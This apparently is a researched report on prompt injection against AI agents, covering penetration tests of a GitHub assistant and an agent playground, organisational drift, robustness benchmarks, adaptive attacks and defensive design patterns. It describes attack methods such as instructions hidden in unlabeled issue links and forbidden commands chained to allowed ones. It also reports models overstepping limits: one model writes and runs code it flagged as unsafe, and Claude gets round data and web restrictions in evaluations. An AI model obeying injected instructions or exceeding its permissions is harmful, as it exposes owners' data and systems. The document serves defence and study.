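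People who take the threat more seriously reply that many attacks never become public. Companies often avoid announcing a theft, and when they do announce one, they may not mention AI, as in Cline's advisory. Records are also poor. The Slack AI and ShadowLeak attacks, for example, would have left a victim's employer with little evidence. An organisation that finds its customer list for sale may have no way to trace the leak to an email that an assistant read months earlier.

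These replies are persuasive about small thefts but much less so about very large ones. A company that loses tens of millions of dollars usually has to explain the loss to auditors, insurers or the police, and some of those cases would probably have become public by now. People can also use under-reporting to defend almost any claim about hidden attacks, because nobody knows whether ten or ten thousand went unreported. The sceptics are probably right that large losses have been rare so far.

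That record is less useful for predicting future attacks, because until recently many assistants could do little besides answer questions. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents grow more capable and attackers use their own agents to cut costs. Bertiger and Wescott, though sceptical of the headlines, also expected attacks on mailbox agents to stay rare only until such agents became the norm. The invoice campaign is an early sign of that change, though one campaign can't establish a trend. The sceptical case will be much stronger if confirmed losses remain this rare after companies have let agents forward mail and handle payments for several years.

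## Why do organisations miss the change, and which procedures catch it?

Confirmed losses to prompt injection are rare, so a company can connect an assistant to strangers' text and see nothing go wrong for months. Its staff will learn that the trust assumption has failed only if somebody checks. One way to check is a penetration test, in which people are allowed to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two commercial products that showed the developers' assumptions had failed. The IBM Research team ran both tests in 2025 and then asked the developers what they had been relying on.

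Earlier research had mostly examined open-source agents. Companies usually apply stricter coding standards and security reviews to their own products, so the team wanted to know whether these products were any safer.

### A GitHub assistant that read outsiders' issues

The first product was an assistant that helped developers fix bugs in GitHub projects. When a developer put a special tag on an issue, the assistant received the issue's text, all its comments and a copy of the project's code. One or more agents found the bug and suggested a fix. If the developer had switched on editing, other agents wrote the new code, a model chose the best version, and the assistant posted it for a developer to approve.

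On a public project, outsiders can open issues and comment on them, so the testers considered an attacker who could do only that and waited for an honest developer to add the tag. The testers had access to the assistant's source code, which sped up their work, but they say a determined outsider could have learned much the same from the assistant's replies.

When an issue contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct. A false error report could make it alter its own copy of the code to match the report, then recommend a fix based on the altered copy. The assistant also posted detailed feedback even when an injection failed, which attackers could use to improve their next attempt. They could practise on their own projects before trying a valuable one.

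A developer who read the issue before tagging it might still have missed the attack. The testers hid instructions inside a link with no visible label, so the assistant read them in the issue's raw text while the developer saw only blank space.

The assistant could also run commands on its server. Its developers had limited it to a list of commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, and had blocked some dangerous options. But at least two of the allowed commands had lesser-known features that could start other programs, so someone could run any code on the server by putting an instruction in an issue. The testers used this to open a command line on the server, and found that the assistant's container could reach cloud storage holding copies of other projects' code. An issue on one project could therefore expose the others' code.

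### A playground for building agents

The second product, which the company had added to an existing chat playground, let customers build chatbot agents from a library of tools and publish them at a public address. Customers could write new tools in Python and let an agent run Python programs. Because the product was meant for experiments, its developers imposed few restrictions and expected customers to add safeguards before putting an agent into production.

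Here the testers acted as a customer attacking the platform. They asked an agent to write a program that would give an outside computer control of the server's command line. The model flagged the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote it and ran it anyway. The testers did not need the model, because a debugging screen let them run their own tools directly.

They could contact any address on the internet from inside the container. They also found security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Some files remained in storage after a session ended, so one customer might have been able to read another's files.

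The developers had left their customers to add the missing safeguards, but only the company could have added most of them. A customer can remove a tool from an agent, but cannot control the network rules of the company's servers or what happens to other customers' files.

Stricter development and review had not removed such flaws from these two products, but two tests are too few to show how common the flaws are in commercial agents.

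### What the developers had relied on

The GitHub assistant's team told the testers that users who tag an issue are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". This assumes that users know what the agent might do and can recognise a malicious issue, but they cannot meaningfully consent to instructions that the page does not display.

The team had also trusted its command lists. The software compared each command with fixed patterns. If a command matched an allowed pattern, the software skipped the check for forbidden ones, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to an allowed one. The team had learned from benchmark runs which commands an honest agent needs, but not what a hostile person could do with them.

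Eykholt and colleagues report a third reason, which they do not tie to one of the products. The developers assumed the company's cloud platform was secure because it had already hosted other applications. But its monitoring did not flag the agents' malicious actions, because they came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. The platform itself had drifted from hosting programs that could do only what their developers had written in advance to hosting agents that could write and run new code at a stranger's request.

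### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when an organisation relaxes a safety rule without bad consequences and the relaxed practice gradually becomes part of its culture. Investigators have partly blamed this for the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies the normalization of deviance to language models. Rehberger observes that companies increasingly let unreliable model output trigger important actions. This usually goes well, so they mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security and lower their guard or drop human oversight.

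Normalization of deviance explains the trust in the cloud platform fairly well, since the developers took its past use as evidence that it was safe for agents. It explains the other decisions less well, because it requires a rule that people know and gradually stop following. The GitHub assistant's team had built an approval step and a command filter, and apparently believed that both worked. The team could have made these mistakes on the first day of the project. Testing the safeguards by trying to get past them would have helped more than stricter discipline.

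The idea may be more useful for predicting what happens after launch. Willison asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection while no headline case has caused real economic harm. An employee who has approved hundreds of harmless actions has little reason to read the next one closely. People inside an organisation may also stop noticing its odd habits. Luu's earlier essay about software companies, *Normalization of deviance*, describes an otherwise pleasant workplace that lost perhaps half of its new hires within a year and regarded this as normal. A reviewer from another team is more likely to find a practice strange.

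### Pressure towards the edge of safe operation

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) offers an explanation of how work can become unsafe without anyone knowingly relaxing a rule. Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety, describes a job as something people can do in many ways within three limits: the company must stay solvent, the workload must be acceptable, and the work must be safe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier methods, and both pressures move the work towards the safety limit.

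Extra safeguards can make this movement harder to see, because breaking one of several defences has no immediate effect. Rasmussen argues that such defences tend to decay under constant pressure to save money. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on which shortcuts others have already taken.

His main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and schedule had each made decisions that suited their own work. Some reduced the ship's stability, and others changed how it docked or put the crew under time pressure. None of these people could easily see how their decisions combined. The email summariser went wrong in a similar way, after a developer added tools that colleagues wanted and an administrator set up a forwarding rule to save work.

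The IBM cases show signs of cost pressure. Reusing the cloud platform saved effort, and the playground's loose restrictions let customers build agents quickly. Eykholt and colleagues also note that monitoring systems seldom blocked an agent's actions, because doing so would have hindered its performance. But the developers they quote do not mention budgets or deadlines, so cost pressure remains an inference.

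Rasmussen's point about multiple defences has better support. The assistant's approval step and its command filter were both weaker than the team believed, but neither weakness had a visible effect until the testers wrote an issue that got past both.

Rasmussen based the model on accident investigations, including those into the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later turned it into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift he described. This result shows that the theory is consistent, but a simulation built on its assumptions cannot establish how often real companies behave this way.

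### Security reviews that happen only once

A review before launch can correctly approve a system, then become out of date when someone connects a new source. Among the IBM cases, this explains the exposure of the cloud platform, which developers had judged safe for one kind of program and then used for another. It may also explain the exposure of the playground, where the company added code execution to an existing chat product. It does not explain the flaws in the GitHub assistant, which was built to read issues, but a launch review could have found those flaws if the reviewers had attacked the assistant.

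Surveys suggest that many organisations do not review the security of their AI tools even once. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% includes 40% whose organisations reviewed tools periodically and 24% whose organisations reviewed them only once. About a third of respondents said their organisation had no process.

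The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries between August and October 2025, including 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives. It wrote the report with Accenture, a consulting company that sells security services. People who agree to answer such a survey probably take security more seriously than most.

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) reports less favourable results. Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of that group, only 24% had practices for managing AI's security risks, and according to Alston Privacy, a third had no plans to introduce them.

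The two surveys are hard to compare. The British sample represents all businesses with some online presence, most of them very small, and a company that is only considering AI may not need safeguards yet. Neither survey asked whether organisations repeat a review when an AI tool gains a new source of input. Even a company with periodic reviews could connect its assistant to a public mailbox the day after a review and leave it exposed until the next one.

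### Who is responsible for an injected instruction?

Both IBM products relied on users for protection, which Eykholt and colleagues see as part of a wider habit. Cloud companies publish documents that divide security duties between themselves and their customers, but AI developers often leave security to a vague instruction to the model or to users who cannot fully judge the risks.

OpenClaw's handling of vulnerability reports is a clearer case of a developer declining responsibility, and OpenClaw gives a reasoned defence of it. A February 2026 copy of its security policy listed all prompt injection attacks as out of scope. OpenClaw has also published a narrower version, which excludes an injection only if it does not get past a policy, a login or a sandbox. The September documentation follows the narrower rule and says the developers close reports of injections it excludes without action.

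For example, a researcher might email an OpenClaw agent, get it to delete a file, and report this to the developers. If the owner has let the agent read that mailbox and delete files, the email has not bypassed any control, so the developers would close the report.

OpenClaw's developers summarise the reasoning as "identity first", "scope next" and "model last". The owner should first decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act. The developers assume people can manipulate the model, so the design should limit the damage when they do. On this view, a report that someone has manipulated the model contains nothing new, whereas a broken login is a fault they can repair. The project also has no budget for paying researchers, so its maintainers have good reason to spend their time on repairable faults.

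The reasoning is sound, and David C gives similar advice about limiting what a confused model can do, but it works only if there is a control for the attack to bypass. OpenClaw has no approval prompts by default, which the documentation describes as intentional. If the owner has not turned on the sandbox either, a stranger's email could lead the agent to run a destructive command, and this would still not count as a vulnerability. Leaving controls out of the default settings therefore reduces the number of attacks the developers have to treat as their problem.

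The other parties can make reasonable excuses too. The model's maker did not give it command-line access, and the owner may not have realised that the default settings did. Of the four explanations, this passing of responsibility fits the IBM evidence best, because it explains both the tag that counted as consent and the playground's missing safeguards.

### Matching procedures to causes

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. The last column below gives the likely effect of each remedy on the IBM products, though nobody has tested them on those products.

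| Cause | Procedure | What it might have done in the IBM cases |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot see the limit of safe use | A written trust assumption | Led someone to check whether users could see everything the assistant read |
| Review happens only at launch | A new review for each added source, audience or action | Prompted a fresh look at the cloud platform before it hosted agents |
| Everyone leaves security to someone else | An inventory with owners and expiry dates | Made a named person responsible for the container's network access |
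| A lack of incidents passes for safety | Exposure scans and test attacks | Revealed the weak command filter earlier |
| The easiest option is unsafe | Safe defaults | Blocked outside connections unless a customer needed them |

A written trust assumption should be specific enough to be proved wrong. For the GitHub assistant, it could have been "The person who tags an issue has seen all the text that the assistant will read." Anyone who compared the page with the raw text of an issue containing a link would have found this false. For the first version of the email summariser, it could have been "Only employees can give it text, and only the employee who supplied the text sees the result." The administrator who later set up the forwarding rule could have checked the plan against that sentence.

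Rasmussen considered this kind of visibility the most promising way to manage risk. He thought people could work more safely close to a known limit than behind a large safety margin that might erode unpredictably. Configuration files are a poor substitute for a plain statement. Eykholt and colleagues found that OpenClaw's permission rules apply at several levels and have a complicated order of priority. A user can therefore write a valid policy that isn't what they meant, and an automatic audit may find nothing wrong with it.

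Any system should get a new review when it gains a source it can read, a group of people who can write to it, or an action it can take. The summariser would have needed a review when it gained access to the mailbox, again when it gained tools for opening links and sending mail, and again when it began to receive messages from the public. A rule that required a review only when the code changed would have missed the last of these. The triggers have to apply wherever staff make connections, including mail settings and the page where administrators approve connectors. They also have to cover changes that suppliers make, since more than a third of the connectors PromptArmor tracked changed within six weeks.

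Some developers already use triggers of this kind. OpenClaw asks operators to work through a checklist, including how to undo the change, before they alter remote access, the rules for private messages, a reverse proxy or public exposure. OpenAI applies a similar rule to its most capable models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise a model's safety report if new integrations increase the risk, and must consider updating it at least every six months. The rule does not cover a customer who connects one of those models to a support inbox.

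Reviews also have to be quick enough for people to do them. Rasmussen observed that workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike by doing so. If every new connection needs two weeks of meetings, staff will classify new connections as something else to avoid the review. Most changes should need only a few minutes to check who can now write to the system, what it can read and what it can do. Staff can reserve a full review for cases where the answers change in a dangerous way.

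An inventory lists a company's AI systems and connections, with a person responsible for each. If a connection has an expiry date, it closes even when that person forgets about it. Microsoft found that staff turned off an agent's login for testing and did not turn it back on. If such exceptions ended automatically after 30 days, the login would come back on and keep strangers out. The case for expiry dates rests more on this reasoning than on measurements. An expired connection can also interrupt a service that customers need, and busy owners may renew everything without looking.

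Employees will also leave some systems off the list, so a company needs another way to find them. As Rasmussen puts it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel". Scanning the company's own network addresses is a good start. The company can do this better than an outside researcher because it can ask each machine's owner whether the public is supposed to have access.

Network scans will not find forwarding rules, so staff could check for them by sending a harmless message with a distinctive phrase to each public address and form, then searching for the phrase in the records of what the company's assistants have read. This works only if those records exist, and Eykholt and colleagues found that agent systems did not always log the model's reasoning, its actions and the results it received.

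### Safe defaults and the case of Office macros

The best measurements of what a default can achieve come from Microsoft Office. Companies automate routine work with macros, which are small programs inside documents. Criminals sent people documents with malicious macros and persuaded them to click a button that switched the macros on. For years, the main protection was the user's decision about whether to click, much like the tag on a GitHub issue.

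Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block an older type of Excel macro by default. In February 2022, it announced that it would do the same for the more common type in files from the internet. Windows labels downloaded files, and Office uses this label to determine which macros to block.

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, published in July 2022, measured a drop of about 66% in attackers' use of attachments with macros between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reported that campaigns using the more common type of these attachments fell from just under 70 in October to about 21 in June.

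Over the same months, campaigns that used container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. A container file, such as a ZIP archive, holds other files. The container received the internet label but the document inside it did not, so Office did not treat the document as coming from outside. Attackers could also put a shortcut to a malicious program in the container instead of a document. Campaigns with shortcut files increased by 1,675%, although such a large percentage usually means there were very few to begin with. *Cyber Threat Actors Evading MOTW for Malware Delivery*, from the security non-profit CIS, also describes the move to container files.

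Attackers had to change file types again in 2023. According to IBM's security researchers, one common type of container file fell to 3% of container deliveries that year, probably because email filters had adjusted. Several groups tried attachments for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, in the first three months of the year. These attachments then largely disappeared, probably because Microsoft blocked dangerous files inside them.

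Proofpoint, which sells email security, counted campaigns rather than victims, so its figures do not show whether fewer people were harmed. One large criminal group could also affect the totals, as the group behind the Emotet malware did in March 2022 by sending more messages. Still, a two-thirds fall in nine months is large for a change that required no action from users. The default made a popular attack less useful and forced criminals to find others, which Microsoft and the makers of email filters then had to deal with.

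Safe defaults are also hard to keep. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* reports that Microsoft withdrew its default block on macros in July 2022 after some customers complained, then restored it within weeks under criticism from security experts. Makers of AI agents can expect similar complaints if they switch off features that people already use. Redis's protected mode reduced this problem by not applying to servers that operators had already configured.

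The macro block depended on a label that recorded where a file came from, and attackers defeated it by delivering files without the label. AI systems have the same weakness when they summarise a long session and mark an outsider's text as the user's. Defaults that restrict actions do not need such a label. For example, a read-only database connection prevents changes whether the request came from the owner or a stranger.

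### When AI companies cut off internet access

In autumn 2026 two leading AI companies adopted a default of no internet access for some of their own work. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI decided to do this after a series of incidents. Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's report.

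Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around restrictions on data and web access. In these cases the models were acting on outside systems, which is the reverse of a stranger reaching an assistant. Anthropic says the cases had minimal effects.

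Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four more serious incidents in which the organisational mistake was partly the same, since people relied on a boundary that nobody had checked. Testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

A laboratory can cut the connection and run many tests on an isolated network, but a support team can't do this because its work is handling customers' messages. The Korean summary also reports a remedy that takes much less effort. Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the test instructions had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Unclear tasks are also common in everyday use, so the company combines such instructions with training and automatic classifiers.

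## Will more robust models make the original assumption harmless?

Written assumptions, reviews and inventories all require an organisation to keep track of who can write to its AI systems. A more robust model could make much of that work unnecessary. If the model reliably ignored instructions in outside content, the email summariser could read mail from the public and would report a malicious message's odd request rather than act on it, so the forwarding rule that nobody reviewed would do little harm.

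By making its model more robust, a vendor can help many customers at once, including those who have forgotten what they connected to it. Redis's protected mode did nothing for servers that still ran old versions, but a company that uses an assistant through its vendor's service may get a more robust model without doing anything. Models have also become more robust. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says its Opus 5 model is nearly immune to prompt injection in the company's own software, where no attack succeeded in 129 browser tests.

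### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI trains its models to follow an "instruction hierarchy". The developer's system instructions rank highest, followed by the user's requests, and text from tools, such as web pages and emails, ranks lowest. In training, the model sees conversations in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, and it learns to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were not there. It is also trained to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the task. The ranking helps only if the model correctly identifies where each passage came from, and Ye and colleagues found that models often judge this by a passage's style instead of its role marker.

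Developers also train models on attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red to write attacks and trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI then trains its main models to resist such attacks while still completing legitimate tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in tests based on GPT-Red, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. Astra also resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranked instructions. In another test, OpenAI gave agents access to a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

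Some of this improvement may come from the models' familiarity with GPT-Red's style. In its jailbreaking tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it reports no such split for prompt injection. Progress has also been uneven. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5.

### Results for recent models

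Companies are hard to compare using their own tests. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's score of 0.963 measured resistance to known attacks in one setting, while a 31.5% attack success rate that Anthropic published came from an attacker that adapted in real time across 129 browser environments. Google's report on Gemini 3 gave no figure.

The best common measure of robustness is a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which runs public competitions to attack leading models. Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on several models and now replays them against others. The tested models act as agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer through its screen, and the attacks are meant to make them steal data, delete files or send money.

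| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The figures for the two GPT models come from OpenAI and the rest from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. The two companies report slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its safeguards against prompt injection, so this difference does not favour Anthropic. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls moderately more capable.

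These scores depend on how recent the attacks are. The Decoder earlier reported 2.0% for Opus 5 on the same benchmark. Anthropic's later figure of 4.8% covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic also changed how it ran the test, but the new attacks probably explain at least part of the increase.

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 in three settings of its own. Each cell in the last two columns below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

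| Setting | Scenarios and attempts | Attacker | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Trained on these scenarios against earlier Claude models | 9.26%, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | The same, but with longer training on more varied attacks | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
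| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Tuned directly to these scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Fixed attacks, first developed against Opus 4.7 | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0%, no scenarios |

The main safeguard is probes that check the results of each tool call for text that looks like an injected instruction. For browsing, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded in the 110 browsing scenarios, but the attacker could not adapt its attacks to get around either safeguard. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of fixed attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios, at 95% confidence.

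### When attackers adapt

Replaying old messages is a weak test of a defence because an attacker whose message fails can rewrite it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaking and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

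Anthropic's two coding tests show a similar pattern in recent commercial models. Gray Swan's original attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts, while the stronger one succeeded in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. With the probes on, the original attacker succeeded in 0.39% of attempts and the stronger one in 18.21%. A customer who had seen only the original attacker's results would have badly underestimated the model's vulnerability to a more determined attacker.

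Anthropic replies that the stronger test is deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact system they want to attack, and repeated attempts raise the chance that somebody notices. This argument is fair for an assistant inside one company, but weaker for OpenClaw, which anyone can download and attack at home, and for services like the GitHub assistant that IBM's researchers tested, where attackers could practise on their own projects.

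Fable 5.1's result in the stronger test is harder to interpret because another model answered most of the requests. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request as possible hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack involved it. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. That is encouraging, but the classifiers may have diverted the attacks that Fable 5.1 would have been least able to resist.

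The robustness of the whole service matters more to a customer than the robustness of the model they pay for. Anthropic added the diversion to stop people misusing a powerful model, but in this test it sent strangers' text to a less robust one. The company says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Defenders can adapt too. OpenAI uses automated monitors partly because it can update them faster than it can retrain a model. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own filters. When an attack gets through, a language model proposes a new filter, and a separate program checks that it catches the attack without blocking ordinary content. New techniques still got past existing defences and the system's initial filters, but the filters it wrote afterwards substantially reduced successful attacks in three kinds of agent.

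The system first has to detect an attack that its current filters missed. It could work well against an attacker who sends the same message to thousands of companies, since one victim's report can protect the rest. It would help much less against a theft that nobody notices, such as the one demonstrated on Slack AI.

### How a low success rate adds up

The earlier calculation about hostile requests to a public chatbot also applies to prompt injection. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. To keep that chance below 1%, a model could fail at most about once in 20,000 attempts.

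Failure rates near 1% are realistic. Anthropic measured a 1.4% rate for an older model, Opus 4.5, when it used a browser with safeguards on and an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. If each attempt independently succeeded at the 0.21% rate OpenAI measured for Astra, an attacker would still have about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, though, and some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. With the probes on, the original coding attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2.05% of attempts. If that rate had applied equally to every attempt in every scenario, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. It did so in only 18, because its successes clustered in the easier ones. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. A single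 attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have included a success, but the actual chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%.

The formula can also underestimate the danger, because attackers learn from their failures. When many companies use the same model, their risks are also linked. Anthropic describes an attacker who sends one malicious email to a thousand mailboxes. If the agents reading them run on the same model with similar instructions, the email may either fail or work against nearly all of them. The average number of victims could be the same as with independent attempts, but most of the harm would come in rare, very large incidents.

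An operator can limit the number of attempts, for example by blocking a sender after several suspicious messages. This works best where attackers have to log in, because someone who writes to a public support address can easily use a new email address each time.

### Why SQL injection had a structural repair

Developers found a way to rule out SQL injection, rather than just lower its success rate. For example, a website might look up customers by name. In the unsafe version, the program joins its own database command to whatever the visitor types in the name box. A visitor can type punctuation that marks the end of the name, followed by more text, which the database treats as part of the command.

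The safe version uses a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the name, so it can only compare whatever the visitor types with the names it stores. This is true even of attacks that nobody has invented yet, and repeated attempts don't help the attacker.

David C argued in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent of the placeholder. The instruction hierarchy is not equivalent because it is a learned tendency, and its strength varies with the wording of the attack. A programmer can confirm that the website uses a placeholder by reading its code, but a tester has to attack a model and count the failures to find out how well it follows its hierarchy.

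Filling in a placeholder is also much simpler than most of the jobs people give to agents. A database never needs to execute the contents of a name field, but an agent may have to follow a recipe or a setup guide. In their survey of prompt injection research, Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks of this kind and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Many had done well on earlier benchmarks by suppressing outside content, which the agent seldom had to act on in those tests.

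David C's argument rules out a guarantee, but training can still help a lot. Companies rely on spam filters despite their mistakes because a missed message usually does little damage. The same could be true of a summariser that shows plain text to one employee. A similar failure rate would be much riskier in an agent that can make payments, especially if strangers can write to it as often as they like.

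### Harms that need no injection

Drift also causes harm without prompt injection. Strangers could open Moltbook's database and some OpenClaw control panels without deceiving a model, so a better model would not have kept them out.

A polite request from the wrong person is a different problem. In the "Agents of Chaos" experiment, people who were allowed to message the agents got private emails just by asking. An instruction hierarchy ranks a user's request above text from tools, but it cannot establish which user is the owner. A model trained to follow the hierarchy more faithfully might even be more willing to give the owner's files to a housemate or colleague who asks for them.

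Anthropic's results suggest that one problem can get worse as the other improves. Fable 5.1 had the company's best score on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Anthropic also found that the underlying model was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. These would include a stranger's claim that the owner has approved a request.

Agents can also disclose data when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, all designed to invite mistakes, so the rates are higher than they would be in ordinary work. Astra caused unintended harm in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving Astra a policy on when to ask the user for approval lowered its rate only slightly, to 3.0%, and the rate of data leaks stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy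 and 4.5% with it). An agent that works only among colleagues may send a file to the wrong department, but if the company has since connected it to customers, the same mistake may send the file outside the company.

More robust models therefore help most when strangers' text reaches an assistant through a mailbox, a ticket or a shared document. Even there, the benefit depends on which model the system uses. People who run Ollama on their own computers choose and update their models themselves, and many of the exposed servers that SentinelLABS and Censys found may still be running the model the owner first installed.

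## Which designs stay safe when untrusted input arrives?

Designers can make a model more robust so that fewer attacks succeed, and they can also assume that some will succeed and limit what the model can do when they do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a high standard for these limits. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's answers must be harmless too, because a link in an answer can carry data out of the system.

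A design is safe by construction if its protection holds whatever an outsider writes. Parameterised queries protect databases in this way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's language models can offer this guarantee, so they propose agents that can do fewer things.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the easiest of these designs to apply, because it only requires counting. It names three properties:

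- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state (for example, delete a file or place an order) or communicate externally.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions or another reliable check must be in place. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property includes changes as well as external communication, so the rule also covers an agent that a stranger could direct to delete files.

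Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. Its developer can remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real mail. The developer can also restrict C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Because C also covers making changes, the agent would have to be unable to alter those systems too.

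The email summariser satisfies the rule at stages one and two, where it has at most A and B. Stage three adds C, so the design has to change. The developer could accept mail only from colleagues, or ask the employee to approve each reply and each link. The first option fails at stage four, because a support address exists to receive strangers' mail. The second still satisfies the rule, but the employee has to approve replies all day. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm actions blindly and that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents working in the background.

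Like the trifecta, the count is also too coarse to reflect the extra risk at stage four. The rule does not cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer, so a stranger can still corrupt a summary at stage two.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

A developer can keep all three properties in one product by dividing the work so that no single model has all three. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, most of which do this in some form.

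| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Pick the wrong action from the list, if the injection is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside data, and the software allows no others | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
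| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and uses models without tools to read outside text | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
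| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the database query but not the wording of the answer |

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, separates the model that can use tools from the model that reads untrusted text. Suppose a user wants to write to someone whose address appears on a web page. The first model has the second find the address, and an ordinary program, the orchestrator, stores the result under a name such as VAR. The first model then issues a command to send a message to VAR without seeing what VAR contains, and the orchestrator fills in the address when it sends the message. Instructions on the page never reach the first model, but the page can still supply the wrong address.

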